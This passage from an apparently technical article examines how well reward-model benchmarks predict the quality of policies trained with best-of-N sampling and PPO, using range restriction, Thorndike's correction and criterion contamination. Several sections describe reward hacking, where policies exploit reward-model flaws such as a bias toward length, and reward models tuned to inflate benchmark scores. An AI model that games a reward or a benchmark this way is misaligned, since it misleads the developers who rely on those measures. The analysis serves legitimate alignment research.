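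Under best-of-N sampling, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so a small change in $\beta$ can move the peak a long way. As an invented example, suppose two reward models both have $\alpha = 1$ under reinforcement learning, but $\beta$ is 0.4 for one and 0.5 for the other. The gains in true reward would be:

| KL divergence from the start | Gain with β = 0.4 | Gain with β = 0.5 |
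|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7.4 | 1.63 | 1.36 |
| 20 | 1.79 | 1.12 |
| 55 | 1.48 | 0.00 |

A developer who stopped at a KL divergence of 1 would think the two reward models were equally good. By a KL divergence of 55, the second policy has lost everything it gained, while the first is still well above its starting point. In the actual reinforcement learning experiments, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for reward models of every size, but larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so quality peaked later.

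They think $\alpha$ mainly reflects random error, while $\beta$ mainly reflects failures on answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length without limit. Answers of ordinary length won't reveal the mistake, but the policy will eventually write answers so long that the extra length no longer helps.

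Gao and colleagues found that quality rose and later fell at much larger KL divergences with reinforcement learning than with best-of-N sampling. Comparing the two methods at the same KL divergence is therefore misleading.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tests the hypothesis that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. Its best-of-1,000 results weakly support this. But loss, unlike accuracy, takes the size of score differences into account. The reward models also shared an architecture and learned from the same gold reward, so they were more alike than those on a public leaderboard.

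Later research found similar patterns with newer methods and models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO when quality is measured by how often GPT-4 prefers the policy's answers.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied how the highest achievable quality depends on the amount of preference data. The gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had up to 4 billion and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain in gold reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Over this range, $\sqrt{\log M}$ increases by only 40%. For the smallest proxies, $\log M$ fits almost as well, but growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fits much worse.

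According to Aouad and colleagues' theory, developers should let the KL divergence grow in line with $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. A hundred times as many comparisons would then justify a KL divergence only about 4.6 higher. They tested only best-of-N sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning. They leave policy training to future work, so it isn't clear how well their formula applies to PPO.

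### A small average error can lead to a large loss

Wen and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Fluri and colleagues whose subtitle is "Low training error does not guarantee low regret". For example, suppose we measure a reward model's error as the average absolute difference between its scores and the true rewards, on a test set of answers drawn from a fixed distribution. One worthless answer has a one-in-a-million probability in this distribution. The reward model scores it 10 points too high, which puts it above every other answer, and gets all the other scores exactly right.

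The average error is only 0.00001. Accuracy would also look nearly perfect. Only about one random pair in 500,000 contains the overrated answer, so a benchmark with a few thousand items would almost certainly miss it. But a policy that maximises the reward model's score without restriction will give that worthless answer every time.

A KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose the starting policy gives the worthless answer one time in a million, and all other answers have equal scores. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, the best policy under the reward model will give the worthless answer more than half the time if it scores just 0.7 points above the rest. The extra 10 points in the example are far more than that.

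A low enough error guarantees a small loss if the test distribution includes every possible answer. If every answer has probability at least $p$ and the average error is $\varepsilon$, no score can be wrong by more than $\varepsilon/p$. The policy that maximises the reward model's score can therefore fall short of the best policy by at most $2\varepsilon/p$, since the reward model can overrate the first policy and underrate the second by at most $\varepsilon/p$ each. But for answers hundreds of words long, $p$ is so small that no achievable error would make this guarantee useful.

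This is a worst case, and real training may never reach it. PPO learns from answers the policy has written, so it may never find a flaw that appears in only one in a million of them. A flaw is more dangerous if small steps towards it also earn higher scores, as they would when a reward model favors longer answers. The policy can then reach very rare answers through a series of more ordinary ones.

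### Similar under best-of-N sampling, different under PPO

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han et al., 2026) compared three ordinary reward models that performed about equally well in best-of-N sampling but differently in PPO. All three had 3 billion parameters and were trained on MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair of answers. The first learned the share of people who preferred each answer, and the second learned only which answer the majority preferred. The third, a Gaussian reward model, gave each answer an average score and a measure of uncertainty.

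| Reward model | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on PPE's human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% |
| Majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% |
| Gaussian | 73.2% | 57.7% |

Under PPO, the policies trained with the majority-label and Gaussian models quickly got worse. Fang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, where policies exploit errors in the reward models. They don't report the same rapid decline for the vote-share model, which had the lowest RewardBench accuracy of the three but the highest accuracy on PPE's human votes.

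The size of the scores may be part of the explanation. If 60% of people prefer an answer, a reward model that learns vote shares should score it about 0.41 points above the alternative. Majority labels record the same pair as a clear win, so training on them keeps pushing the scores further apart. Fang and colleagues confirmed that majority labels produced larger score differences. For the Gaussian model, multiplying every average score and standard deviation by the same number doesn't change its predicted preferences, so preference pairs can't determine how large its scores should be.

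The scale of the scores doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, but in PPO, doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the KL penalty. Unless a developer rescales the scores first, a reward model with larger score differences will let the policy move further from its starting point. Razin and colleagues found that larger differences also speed up training, but the policy can then learn the reward model's mistakes faster too.

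Fang and colleagues' own method adds two rough labels for each answer, one for whether it meets a low standard of quality and one for whether it meets a high standard. These labels, which come from another reward model or a language model, fix the size of the Gaussian model's scores. The three versions tested scored between 78.4% and 82.1% on RewardBench, did better than the ordinary reward models in best-of-N sampling, and stayed stable under PPO. RewardBench therefore correctly ranked these versions above the ordinary models, although its scores did not predict which of the ordinary models would hold up best. The policy had only 1 billion parameters, and a single reward model, UltraRM-13b, evaluated its answers to 500 prompts, so the result may not hold for larger policies or human judges.

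## What happens to the correlation when only good reward models are compared?

Across all 17 reward models in the PPO experiment by Malik and colleagues, the RewardBench 2 score has a correlation of 0.72 with the quality of the trained policy. When the three very poor reward models are removed, leaving the 14 that score above 45, the correlation is −0.72 (both calculated from the published scores). A benchmark's correlation with policy quality therefore depends on which reward models are compared, and anyone who quotes it needs to know which ones were included.

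### Judging an entrance test by the students who got in

Psychologists know this problem from admissions tests. A medical school checking whether its entrance test predicts success on the course has test scores for every applicant, but grades only for those it admitted. In *Selection and academic success of medical students in Hamburg, Germany*, for example, only 22.7% of applicants had enrolled and had outcome data.

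The admitted students mostly did well on the test, so their scores differ little. Everything else that affects their grades, such as diligence, health and luck, varies about as much as before. The test therefore explains a smaller share of the differences in grades, and the correlation falls, an effect called range restriction. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, cite the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge a selection exam by how well it predicts the order of merit among those selected.

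*A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two forms of range restriction. It is direct if a school admits people on the test score itself, and indirect if the school uses another variable, such as an interview or a total of several scores, that is usually correlated with the test, the outcome or both. Similarly, a researcher who selects the top reward models on RewardBench restricts the range of RewardBench scores directly. Selecting the most downloaded reward models restricts it indirectly, provided that people tend to download high scorers.

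The next table shows how much direct restriction lowers a correlation if scores and outcomes follow a bivariate normal distribution.

| Reward models included | Correlation if it is 0.5 overall | Correlation if it is 0.8 overall |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Top half by score | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Top fifth | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Top tenth | 0.23 | 0.48 |

If a straight line relates benchmark scores to outcomes, comparing only the reward models with high scores shrinks a positive correlation but doesn't make it negative, however high the cutoff, except by chance in a small sample. A change from 0.72 to −0.72 needs some other explanation.

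### Thorndike's correction

In 1949 the psychologist Robert Thorndike presented formulas for estimating the correlation in the full group from the correlation in the selected group. The one for direct restriction, known as Case 2, is by far the most widely used, according to Le and Schmidt (2006):

$$\hat\rho = \frac{(S/s)\,r}{\sqrt{1 + r^2\,(S^2/s^2 - 1)}}.$$

Here $r$ is the correlation in the selected group, $s$ and $S$ are the predictor's standard deviations in the selected group and the full group, and $\hat\rho$ is the estimated correlation in the full group.

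Suppose a researcher trains policies against nine leading reward models. The reward models' benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 4 points and a correlation of 0.30 with policy quality. Among all available reward models, the standard deviation is 12 points. Then $S/s = 3$, and the estimated correlation for the full group is $0.9/\sqrt{1 + 0.09 \times 8} = 0.69$.

The formula assumes that the same straight line relates scores to outcomes over the whole range, and that outcomes scatter equally around that line at every score. In the example, if the variance of policy quality among the nine is 1, the line accounts for 0.09 of it and the scatter for 0.91. In the full group, the variance of the scores is nine times as large, so the line accounts for 0.81, while the scatter is still 0.91. The line's share of the total variance is therefore $0.81/1.72 = 0.47$, and the correlation is the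 square root of that, 0.69.

A researcher who has outcomes only for the selected group can't check whether either assumption holds outside it. The corrected figure is also imprecise. Brown, Oswald and Converse note in *Correlation Adjustment Equations* that correcting a correlation reduces its bias but increases its standard error. With nine reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.30 runs from −0.45 to 0.80. Applying the correction to both ends gives an interval from −0.84 to 0.97 for the corrected value of 0.69.

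Even much larger samples leave a lot of uncertainty. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated 1,000 applicants competing for 100 places, with admission based on the sum of a test score and school grades. Thorndike's formula for indirect selection gave correlations that were 0.02 too low on average, but in 95% of the simulations the error ranged from −0.24 to 0.15. The formula for direct selection, which doesn't fit this case, gave correlations that were 0.14 too low on average.

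Psychologists still recommend routinely correcting the correlation. Pfaffel and colleagues and Zimmermann and colleagues both cite research in which corrected correlations were less biased than uncorrected ones, even when the correction's assumptions didn't fully hold. If a benchmark's builders found a weak correlation among leading reward models, they could therefore reasonably argue that the correlation across all reward models must be stronger. Whether they would be right depends on how the reward models are used.

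### The same reward models under best-of-N and PPO

Malik and colleagues tested the same 17 reward models with both best-of-16 sampling and PPO, so their results show how comparing only good reward models affects the correlation in each case. The correlations below are calculated from their published scores. As before, "matched" means that a reward model suits the policy in both its base model and its training prompts. The paper lists two sets of benchmark scores that differ by up to 0.6 points, and the calculations use the set published alongside scores on other benchmarks.

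| Reward models included | Number | Standard deviation of RewardBench 2 scores | Correlation with best-of-16 results | Correlation with PPO results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 18.1 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| All except the worst | 16 | 13.0 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| All above 45 | 14 | 6.6 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| Matched | 12 | 19.2 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Matched and above 45 | 9 | 5.9 | 0.71 | −0.26 |

The best-of-16 correlation falls about as much as the theory of range restriction predicts. Removing the three lowest scorers cuts the standard deviation of the scores from 18.1 to 6.6. Given the correlation of 0.91 across all 17 reward models, Thorndike's formula, used in reverse, predicts 0.63 for the remaining 14, and the actual correlation is 0.65. A researcher who had only those 14 and applied the formula in the usual direction would have estimated 0.92 for the full set, close to the actual 0.91. With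 so few reward models, such close agreement is partly luck, but it shows that benchmark scores are still informative when all the reward models are fairly good.

With PPO, the formula predicts a fall from 0.72 to 0.35, but the actual correlation among the 14 is −0.72. A researcher who had only those 14 and applied the correction would have arrived at −0.94 and concluded that, over the full range, a higher score almost guarantees a worse policy. For the matched reward models, the correction turns −0.26 into −0.65, but the actual correlation across all 12 is 0.88.

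Thorndike's formula never changes the sign of a correlation, and when the full range is wider than the restricted one, it always moves the correlation away from zero. If something other than range restriction has made the correlation negative, the formula makes it more negative and increases the error. This experiment had two such causes, a plateau in policy quality and a mismatch between some reward models and the policy.

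### The plateau

The 12 matched reward models show the plateau most clearly, because all of them suit the policy. Their correlation of 0.88 depends on the three lowest scorers as a group. It stays at 0.88 without the lowest one, but falls to 0.65 without the lowest two and to −0.26 without all three.

If range restriction were the only cause, the correlation among the remaining nine reward models should have been about 0.51. The observed correlation was −0.26, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to 0.49, which only just excludes 0.51. The slope is better evidence because, if scores and outcomes are linearly related, selecting reward models by score shrinks the correlation but doesn't change the slope.

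Across the 12 matched reward models, the policy's average result rises by 0.30 points for each additional point on the benchmark. At that rate, policies trained with the lowest- and highest-scoring of the nine good models, which are 18.7 points apart, would differ by about 5.5 points. Instead, the slope among the nine is −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Even at the top of that interval, the policies would differ by only about 0.7 points. Although a narrow range of scores can hide a real slope, this range is wide enough to show that the slope is close to zero.

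The scatter isn't equal either. The nine policies' results have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, while a straight line fitted to all 12 typically misses by about 3 points. Both of Thorndike's assumptions fail, and too badly for the usual reassurance about minor violations to apply.

A correlation of −0.26 could easily arise by chance among nine reward models even if their scores had no effect on the policy, so it is not evidence that higher scores make the policy worse.

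### The match with the policy

Adding the other five reward models, three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and two trained on different prompts, makes this flat relationship strongly negative. All five have high benchmark scores, but they produced worse policies than the nine good matched reward models did.

Among the 14 reward models that score above 45, a very high score is mostly a sign that the reward model doesn't match the policy. About 93% of the negative covariance between scores and PPO results comes from differences between the averages of three groups: matched reward models, those with different prompts, and those with a different base model. When each reward model is compared only with others in its group, the correlation is −0.24, with an interval from −0.72 to 0.39.

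The −0.72 means that a developer who chose the highest-scoring of these 14 reward models would have picked a poor match for the policy. It doesn't give a developer reason to expect a worse policy from raising a reward model's score while keeping the same base model and prompts. The figure also depends on the choice of policy. Nobody has tested this, but if Malik and colleagues had trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead, the three highest-scoring reward models would have shared the policy's base model, and the correlation might well have been positive.

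The mismatch also explains why the correlation is only 0.21 without the worst reward model. The five mismatched reward models lower the correlation, even though the two remaining low scorers raise it.

### Very bad reward models can inflate a correlation

The opposite of range restriction is range enhancement, where a study includes a wider range than people meet in practice. Malik and colleagues did this by training some reward models on reversed preferences. Two of the three low scorers in their PPO experiment scored about the same as random guessing or worse, and no developer would consider using them.

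Including low-scoring reward models raises the correlation even if the relationship between scores and quality is the same across the whole range. The three low scorers made the standard deviation of the scores 2.7 times as large. Under Thorndike's assumptions, that increase would raise a correlation of 0.30 among realistic candidates to 0.65.

Testing across a wide range of scores can be fair. During the Second World War, American military psychologists tested recruits for pilot training and then let low scorers train as well. SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organisational psychology, reports that 42% of these recruits would normally have been excluded because of their scores. Recruits who did better on the tests were more likely to complete the training and less likely to have accidents. This was a fair test of the selection procedure because the low scorers were real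 applicants whom it would normally have turned away.

Reward models trained on reversed preferences are not real candidates for use in training. Researchers choose how many to include and how bad to make them, and both choices affect the correlation. Wen and colleagues likewise set the range of accuracy in their simulation by swapping labels. Such controls can show whether a benchmark detects a reward model with a serious fault, such as labels reversed by a programming error. Reporting how many faulty models the benchmark detected would be clearer than letting them raise a correlation that readers may apply to good reward models.

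### Selecting on two qualities at once

Selection can also create a negative correlation where none existed. To illustrate this, Zimmermann and colleagues describe a school that ranks 1,000 applicants by the sum of their test score and school grades and admits the top 20%. The correlation between test scores and grades is 0.01 among all applicants but −0.71 among those admitted. An applicant with poor grades needs an excellent test score to get in, and vice versa, so the admitted students include people who are strong on one and weak on the other, but nobody who is weak on both.

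Looking only at admitted applicants can make a useful predictor look harmful. In the example, success on the course correlates at 0.60 with the test and at 0.20 with school grades in the population the applicants come from. From those figures, the expected correlation between grades and success in the top 20% is −0.17. Better grades still go with more success overall, but within the admitted group they mainly indicate a lower test score, and the test predicts success better than grades do.

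The same could happen when researchers pick reward models for an experiment. Suppose they consider each reward model's benchmark score and reputation, and that reputation reflects how well the model has worked in training. They would then include a reward model with a modest score only if people had found it very useful, but they would include one with a top score regardless. Among the reward models they pick, higher scores would tend to go with weaker reputations and could go with worse policies.

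### Why did RewardBench correlate negatively in PPE?

Frick and colleagues chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores because they expected these to be the hardest to tell apart. Among the nine, the scores correlated negatively with users' ratings of the trained policies. They interpret this as a sign that RewardBench stopped tracking the quality of training as reward models improved. But choosing the models this way could have produced a negative correlation even if RewardBench was a useful predictor overall.

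Chance alone could produce a negative correlation among good reward models. If RewardBench scores correlate at 0.5 with policy quality across all reward models, the expected correlation in the top fifth is 0.26, and a random sample of nine from that group would give a negative correlation about 26% of the time. If the overall correlation is 0.8, that probability falls to about 7%.

Selecting reward models by popularity could lower the correlation further if the models became popular because they trained good policies. RewardBench scores would then be like school grades in the admissions example. Selection wouldn't have this effect if popularity simply followed RewardBench rank. There is no way to correct for such a drop afterwards, because Thorndike's formula for indirect selection needs a score for the variable behind the selection, and Frick and colleagues give no score for popularity.

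The selection also gave PPE an advantage over RewardBench. The nine reward models' accuracies on PPE's human votes have a standard deviation of 3.0 points, compared with 2.8 for all 13 reward models that Frick and colleagues scored on those votes (excluding a simple rule that always prefers the longer answer). Their selection therefore didn't narrow the spread of PPE scores, but by design it favoured one end of the RewardBench range. PPE may well be the better predictor even without this advantage.

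On the other hand, Malik and colleagues' results suggest that the failure among good reward models could be real. They also scored their 17 reward models on the first RewardBench. Its correlation with PPO results is 0.81 across all 17, but −0.81 across the 14 that scored above 76 on it, again calculated from the published scores. Among good reward models, higher RewardBench scores have therefore gone with worse policies in two experiments that used different training methods and different measures of quality, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, though, most of the effect again comes from mismatched reward models. The correlation is only −0.10 among the nine good matched ones.

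There is also some evidence that training data can raise RewardBench scores without improving policies. Malik and colleagues say Skywork curated its collection of 80,000 existing pairs to produce very high scores on existing benchmarks. Two reward models trained only on these pairs scored 87.1 and 88.3 on RewardBench, while six with the same base model, trained only on the GPT-4o-labelled pairs, scored between 76.2 and 78.8. Yet the two Skywork-trained models produced worse policies than the other six, although the mismatch in prompts may explain part of that.

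Frick and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their nine reward models included two from Skywork, and users rated neither of the policies trained with those two above the starting model. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the ones they trained themselves. They suggest that some developers may have tuned their reward models to the first version. If so, some reward models at the top of the leaderboard would have scores that overstate their quality, and comparing models with a wider range of scores would not fix that.

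Both explanations could be partly true, and nine reward models are too few to separate them. Selection probably made RewardBench look like a worse guide to the whole field than it was, but the results from Malik and colleagues suggest that selection isn't the full explanation. Under either explanation, a developer in 2024 had no good reason to pick one RewardBench leader over another because of a small difference in score.

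### Which range matters for which decision

A school deciding whether to use a test to select students needs the correlation across all applicants. Developers sometimes need the equivalent correlation across all reward models, but often they have already discarded the weak ones and want to know which of the rest is best. They then need the correlation among good reward models, without a correction for range restriction, because that correction estimates the correlation across the full range.

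The PPO results from Malik and colleagues give a different answer for each of three common decisions:

| Decision | Relevant reward models | Correlation with PPO results |
|---|---|---|
| Discard bad reward models before training | Matched, with the full range of scores | 0.88 |
| Choose among good reward models built for the policy | Matched and above 45 | −0.26 |
| Download a high scorer, whatever its base model and training data | All above 45 | −0.72 |

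The wide range of reward models is appropriate for testing whether the benchmark can be used to discard bad ones, as long as the low scorers resemble failures that could really occur. The 0.88 correlation comes partly from reward models that were made bad on purpose, so it probably overstates how well the benchmark would sort the weak reward models a developer ordinarily produces.

A developer choosing among good reward models built for their own policy should treat the score as uninformative in this range, rather than prefer lower scores because the correlation is slightly negative. The slope is more useful to them than the correlation because it shows that even a large difference in score corresponded to a difference of at most about 0.7 points in the trained model's performance.

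The correlation of −0.72 is the least likely to carry over to another project, because it reflects the five mismatched reward models among the 14, and a different policy would change which ones are mismatched. A developer can avoid most of this problem by restricting the list to reward models that share the policy's base model and training prompts. That narrows the range of scores further, but it removes the main reason the highest-scoring models produced some of the worst policies.

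## How can the benchmark and the measure of final quality contaminate each other?

A benchmark score can correlate with the measured quality of trained policies even if it is unrelated to their true quality. This happens when something irrelevant, such as a preference for long answers, affects both measurements. Testing more reward models doesn't fix this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the misleading correlation.

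### Contamination, deficiency and leakage

Personnel psychologists distinguish two faults in an outcome measure, or criterion. Criterion contamination means that something other than the intended quality affects the measure. Criterion deficiency means that the measure leaves out part of that quality. If a company judges its salespeople by total sales, the measure is contaminated because some of them have richer territories, and deficient because it leaves out how they treat customers. Messick described the same two faults in tests.

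Contamination is especially misleading when the predictor influences the measure of quality. If supervisors have seen recruits' test scores, they may rate the high scorers more generously. The test then appears to predict good work because it influenced the ratings.

Leakage distorts the benchmark score, which is the predictor. A reward model that has trained on benchmark items can get an inflated score even if the measure of final quality is perfect.

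### How a shared taste creates a correlation

Suppose reward models differ in two independent ways: $q$, how much they improve a policy's true quality, and $s$, how strongly they favour a certain style. Policies trained against a reward model with a high $s$ pick up that style. If all the variables have a variance of 1, and $e$ and $f$ are independent noise, we can write the benchmark score $x$ and the measured outcome $y$ as

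$$x = aq + bs + e, \qquad y = cq + ds + f, \qquad r_{xy} = ac + bd.$$

The term $ac$ comes from quality and the term $bd$ from style. If half the variance in the benchmark score comes from style and half from noise, then $a = 0$ and $b = 0.71$. If half the variance in the outcome comes from quality and half from style, then $c = d = 0.71$. The observed correlation is then $bd = 0.50$, although the benchmark score is unrelated to true quality.

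The table shows this case and four others, all with invented numbers.

| Source of variance in the benchmark score | Source of variance in the outcome | Observed correlation | Benchmark's correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% style, 50% noise | 50% quality, 50% style | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 64% quality, 36% noise | 100% quality | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 64% quality, 36% noise | 50% quality, 50% style | 0.57 | 0.80 |
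| 64% quality, 36% style | 50% quality, 50% style | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 64% quality, 36% dislike of the style | 50% quality, 50% style | 0.14 | 0.80 |

Contamination raises the correlation only when it pushes both measurements in the same direction. If it affects only the measure of final quality, it lowers the correlation and makes a good benchmark look mediocre. The last row could describe a case where the people who judge the final policies like long answers and the benchmark contains only RM-Bench's hardest comparisons, in which the correct answer is short and the wrong one is long.

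Deficiency can also make a benchmark look less or more predictive than it is. An outcome measure that leaves out long conversations makes a benchmark that tests them look worse than it is. If the benchmark leaves them out too, the two can agree perfectly even when the policy handles long conversations badly.

### Benchmarks that share items with the outcome tests

Frick and colleagues say that RewardBench took many of its answer pairs from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two tests of chat models. Their own benchmark, PPE, uses prompts from MATH and IFEval. Malik and colleagues later used MATH, IFEval and AlpacaEval 2 to measure best-of-N results. Anyone who uses RewardBench or PPE to predict those results is therefore partly comparing a test with itself.

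This overlap tends to raise the correlation, because a lucky correct answer on a shared item raises both scores. Suppose a benchmark and an outcome test have 500 items each and measure exactly the same ability, and the reward models' true accuracies average 60% with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The sampling error in each score is also 2.2 points. With no shared items, the two tests would correlate at 0.50. If they shared half their items, with the same answers, the correlation would be 0.75, and if they shared all of them, it would be 1.

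The scores that Malik and colleagues published allow a rough check of how much this matters. The table uses correlations calculated from those scores to show how well five benchmarks predict the best-of-16 results of the 14 reward models that score above 45 on RewardBench 2.

| Benchmark | Known overlap with the outcome tests | Correlation with best-of-16 results |
|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | None | 0.88 |
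| PPE, automatically checked answers | MATH, IFEval | 0.85 |
| RM-Bench | Uses RewardBench's pool of prompts | 0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 | None | 0.65 |
| RewardBench | AlpacaEval | 0.43 |

Shared tests don't seem to be the main reason for the correlations. If they were, RewardBench should have a higher correlation than PPE's human votes, but the votes have the highest correlation and RewardBench the lowest. Shared tests may still have raised the correlation for the automatically checked half of PPE, and fourteen reward models are too few to rank the benchmarks reliably.

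### Leakage and tuning in the Skywork case

Leakage usually lowers the correlation between benchmark scores and final quality, because it raises some reward models' scores without improving the policies they train. Suppose benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and correlate at 0.80 with quality. If a random half of the reward models gain 10 points from leaked items, the correlation falls to 0.57. If the outcome test also contains the leaked items, however, the reward model chooses better answers in that test too, and the correlation can rise.

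Tuning to a benchmark can have the same effect without any leaked items. A developer might keep adjusting the training data until the score rises, and end up with a reward model that is good at the benchmark's types of question but little else. Malik and colleagues found that the two versions of RewardBench agreed less for other developers' reward models than for their own, which they saw as a possible sign of such tuning. However, those models probably differ more in design and training data, which could weaken the agreement without any tuning.

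Skywork selected its 80,000 preference pairs with benchmark scores in mind, and they provide a more direct test. Malik and colleagues trained one reward model on these pairs and two on the pairs labelled by GPT-4o. All three used the same base model, learning rate and number of passes over the data.

| Test | Trained on Skywork's pairs | Trained on GPT-4o's labels (two models) |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.1 | 78.8 and 78.7 |
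| RewardBench 2 | 65.8 | 60.0 and 58.9 |
| RM-Bench | 66.1 | 66.9 and 67.3 |
| PPE, automatically checked answers | 59.5 | 60.8 and 58.8 |
| PPE, human votes | 61.0 | 63.5 and 63.4 |
| Best-of-16 average | 49.2 | 53.6 and 53.0 |

The reward model trained on Skywork's pairs leads by about 8 points on RewardBench, but it is no better on RM-Bench or PPE and is worse at best-of-16 sampling. Memorisation can't easily explain the whole pattern, however much RewardBench material the pairs contained, because the model still leads by about 6 points on RewardBench 2, where most of the prompts were new, yet loses that lead on RM-Bench, which uses RewardBench's pool of prompts with different answers.

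A better explanation is that the two versions of RewardBench contain a similar type of item. The first includes adversarial examples from LLMBar, where some wrong answers respond to a slightly different request. Malik and colleagues followed LLMBar's method when they built the Focus domain of RewardBench 2. Reward models trained on Skywork's pairs scored very high on Focus. Without that domain, the best reward model with this base averages 61.3 on RewardBench 2 when trained on Skywork's pairs and 61.9 when trained on GPT-4o's labels, so Skywork's lead disappears.

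The high Focus score may still be useful. Noticing that an answer has missed the question is a real skill, and the weak best-of-16 results could partly reflect outcome tests that don't measure this skill directly. To find out, researchers would need to test whether policies trained against reward models with high Focus scores stay on topic more often.

Either way, the case shows that writing new prompts can't rule out contamination. Because its prompts are new, RewardBench 2 shares no items with widely used tests, and reward models trained before its release couldn't have learned from its prompts. But developers can still tune to a familiar type of item, or train on the prompts after publication. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPE could leak too, and suggest replacing its human votes with newly collected ones as needed.

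### One website supplied the benchmark, the prompts and the votes

In PPE's validation experiment, the benchmark's human votes, 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts and the votes on the final policies all came from Chatbot Arena. Frick and colleagues took the benchmark votes and the 7,000 prompts from the same sample of 50,000 votes. They state that the other 1,000 training prompts are not in PPE, but don't say this about the 7,000. PPE contains 16,038 votes, about a third of the sample. If they chose the 7,000 prompts at random without excluding PPE's, at least 2,200 or so would also be in PPE.

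Using the same prompts in the benchmark and the training data would probably raise the correlation between benchmark accuracy and the trained model's quality. A reward model that scores a prompt's answers accurately in the benchmark is likely to label answers to the same prompt accurately when it creates the training data. The simulation by Wen and colleagues supports this, since accuracy became a worse predictor of PPO results as they reworded more of the benchmark's prompts.

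Visitors to the same website also judged both the benchmark answers and the final policies, so any taste they share affects both the benchmark and the measure of final quality. Some may have voted in both. Frick and colleagues report 6,120 voters for each set, but the repeated number is probably a mistake. It matches the 12,190 final votes, which averaged 1.99 per person, and the benchmark has a different number of votes.

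### When is shared material relevant?

Frick and colleagues could reply that the shared source is a strength. If a developer wants to please people like Chatbot Arena's visitors, those visitors' tastes are part of the quality the benchmark should predict. A policy could then legitimately win votes because visitors like clear headings. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, similarly argues that reward models often have to reflect the rules and preferences of a particular application, which makes general benchmarks less useful for comparing them.

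This is a good reply for that developer, because contamination depends on what the outcome is supposed to measure. The same preference for headings would be contamination for someone building a medical assistant, whose users need correct advice more than attractive formatting. A correlation based on Chatbot Arena votes could mislead the medical developer even if it is exactly right for a general chatbot.

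The reply justifies using the same kinds of prompts and people, but not the same individual prompts. Future users will mostly ask new questions, so a benchmark will seem more predictive than it is if it predicts quality partly because its own prompts were used in training. Researchers could avoid this problem and keep the benchmark relevant by dividing the website's prompts and voters into two groups, one for the benchmark and the other for training and the final votes.

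### How much did style matter in PPE?

To adjust the policies' ratings for style, Frick and colleagues controlled for the length of answers and their use of Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text. They added these features to the Bradley-Terry model they used to turn votes into ratings. In simplified form, the probability that policy A beats policy B becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma z)}}.$$

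Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the policies' strengths, $z$ is the difference in style between their answers, and $\gamma$ is how much voters like that style. If two policies are equally strong and $\gamma z = 0.2$, the one with the favoured style has a 55% chance of winning the vote. Including $\gamma z$ in the model keeps this advantage from inflating the policy's rating.

The best policy's lead over the starting model fell from 38 points to 32, so length and Markdown accounted for about a sixth of it. The next table, calculated from the published tables, shows the effect on the correlations with policy ratings.

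| Predictor | Original ratings | Style-controlled ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on PPE's human votes | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Best-of-N results on PPE's automatically checked prompts | 0.59 | 0.58 |

*Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a shorter account of the benchmark by Frick, Li and colleagues, reports that controlling for style slightly lowered the correlations for human votes and left those for correctness unchanged. This is what one would expect if the benchmark and the final votes both modestly favored length and formatting. But most of the correlation remains, so that shared preference can't be the main reason for it. Removing the two Athene reward models matters much more, lowering the style-controlled correlation for human votes to only 0.24.

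Style control adjusts only for the features that researchers include. Gehrmann cites evidence that reward models may also favour confident-sounding answers, and that models can learn to match users' beliefs instead of giving truthful answers. Voters could share these preferences, and controlling for length and Markdown wouldn't remove them. Style control may also discount real quality, such as when a longer answer wins because it includes a necessary warning.

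### Can a different judge solve the problem?

When the same language model labels the benchmark and grades the final policies, its preferences affect both measurements and tend to raise the correlation between them. Any other shared standard can have the same effect, and the counsellors' replies may have had it in the psychotherapy benchmark PRMB.

In RewardBench 2, the reward models and the benchmark share a judge, GPT-4o. It labelled the 270,000 pairs that Malik and colleagues used to train many of their reward models, and it helped label the benchmark's Factuality and Safety domains. Reward models trained on its labels could therefore score higher on the benchmark for sharing its preferences. Most of the outcome tests check answers against a fixed standard, so this advantage would usually lower the correlation between benchmark scores and policy quality. AlpacaEval 2 is an exception, because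 a language model grades it.

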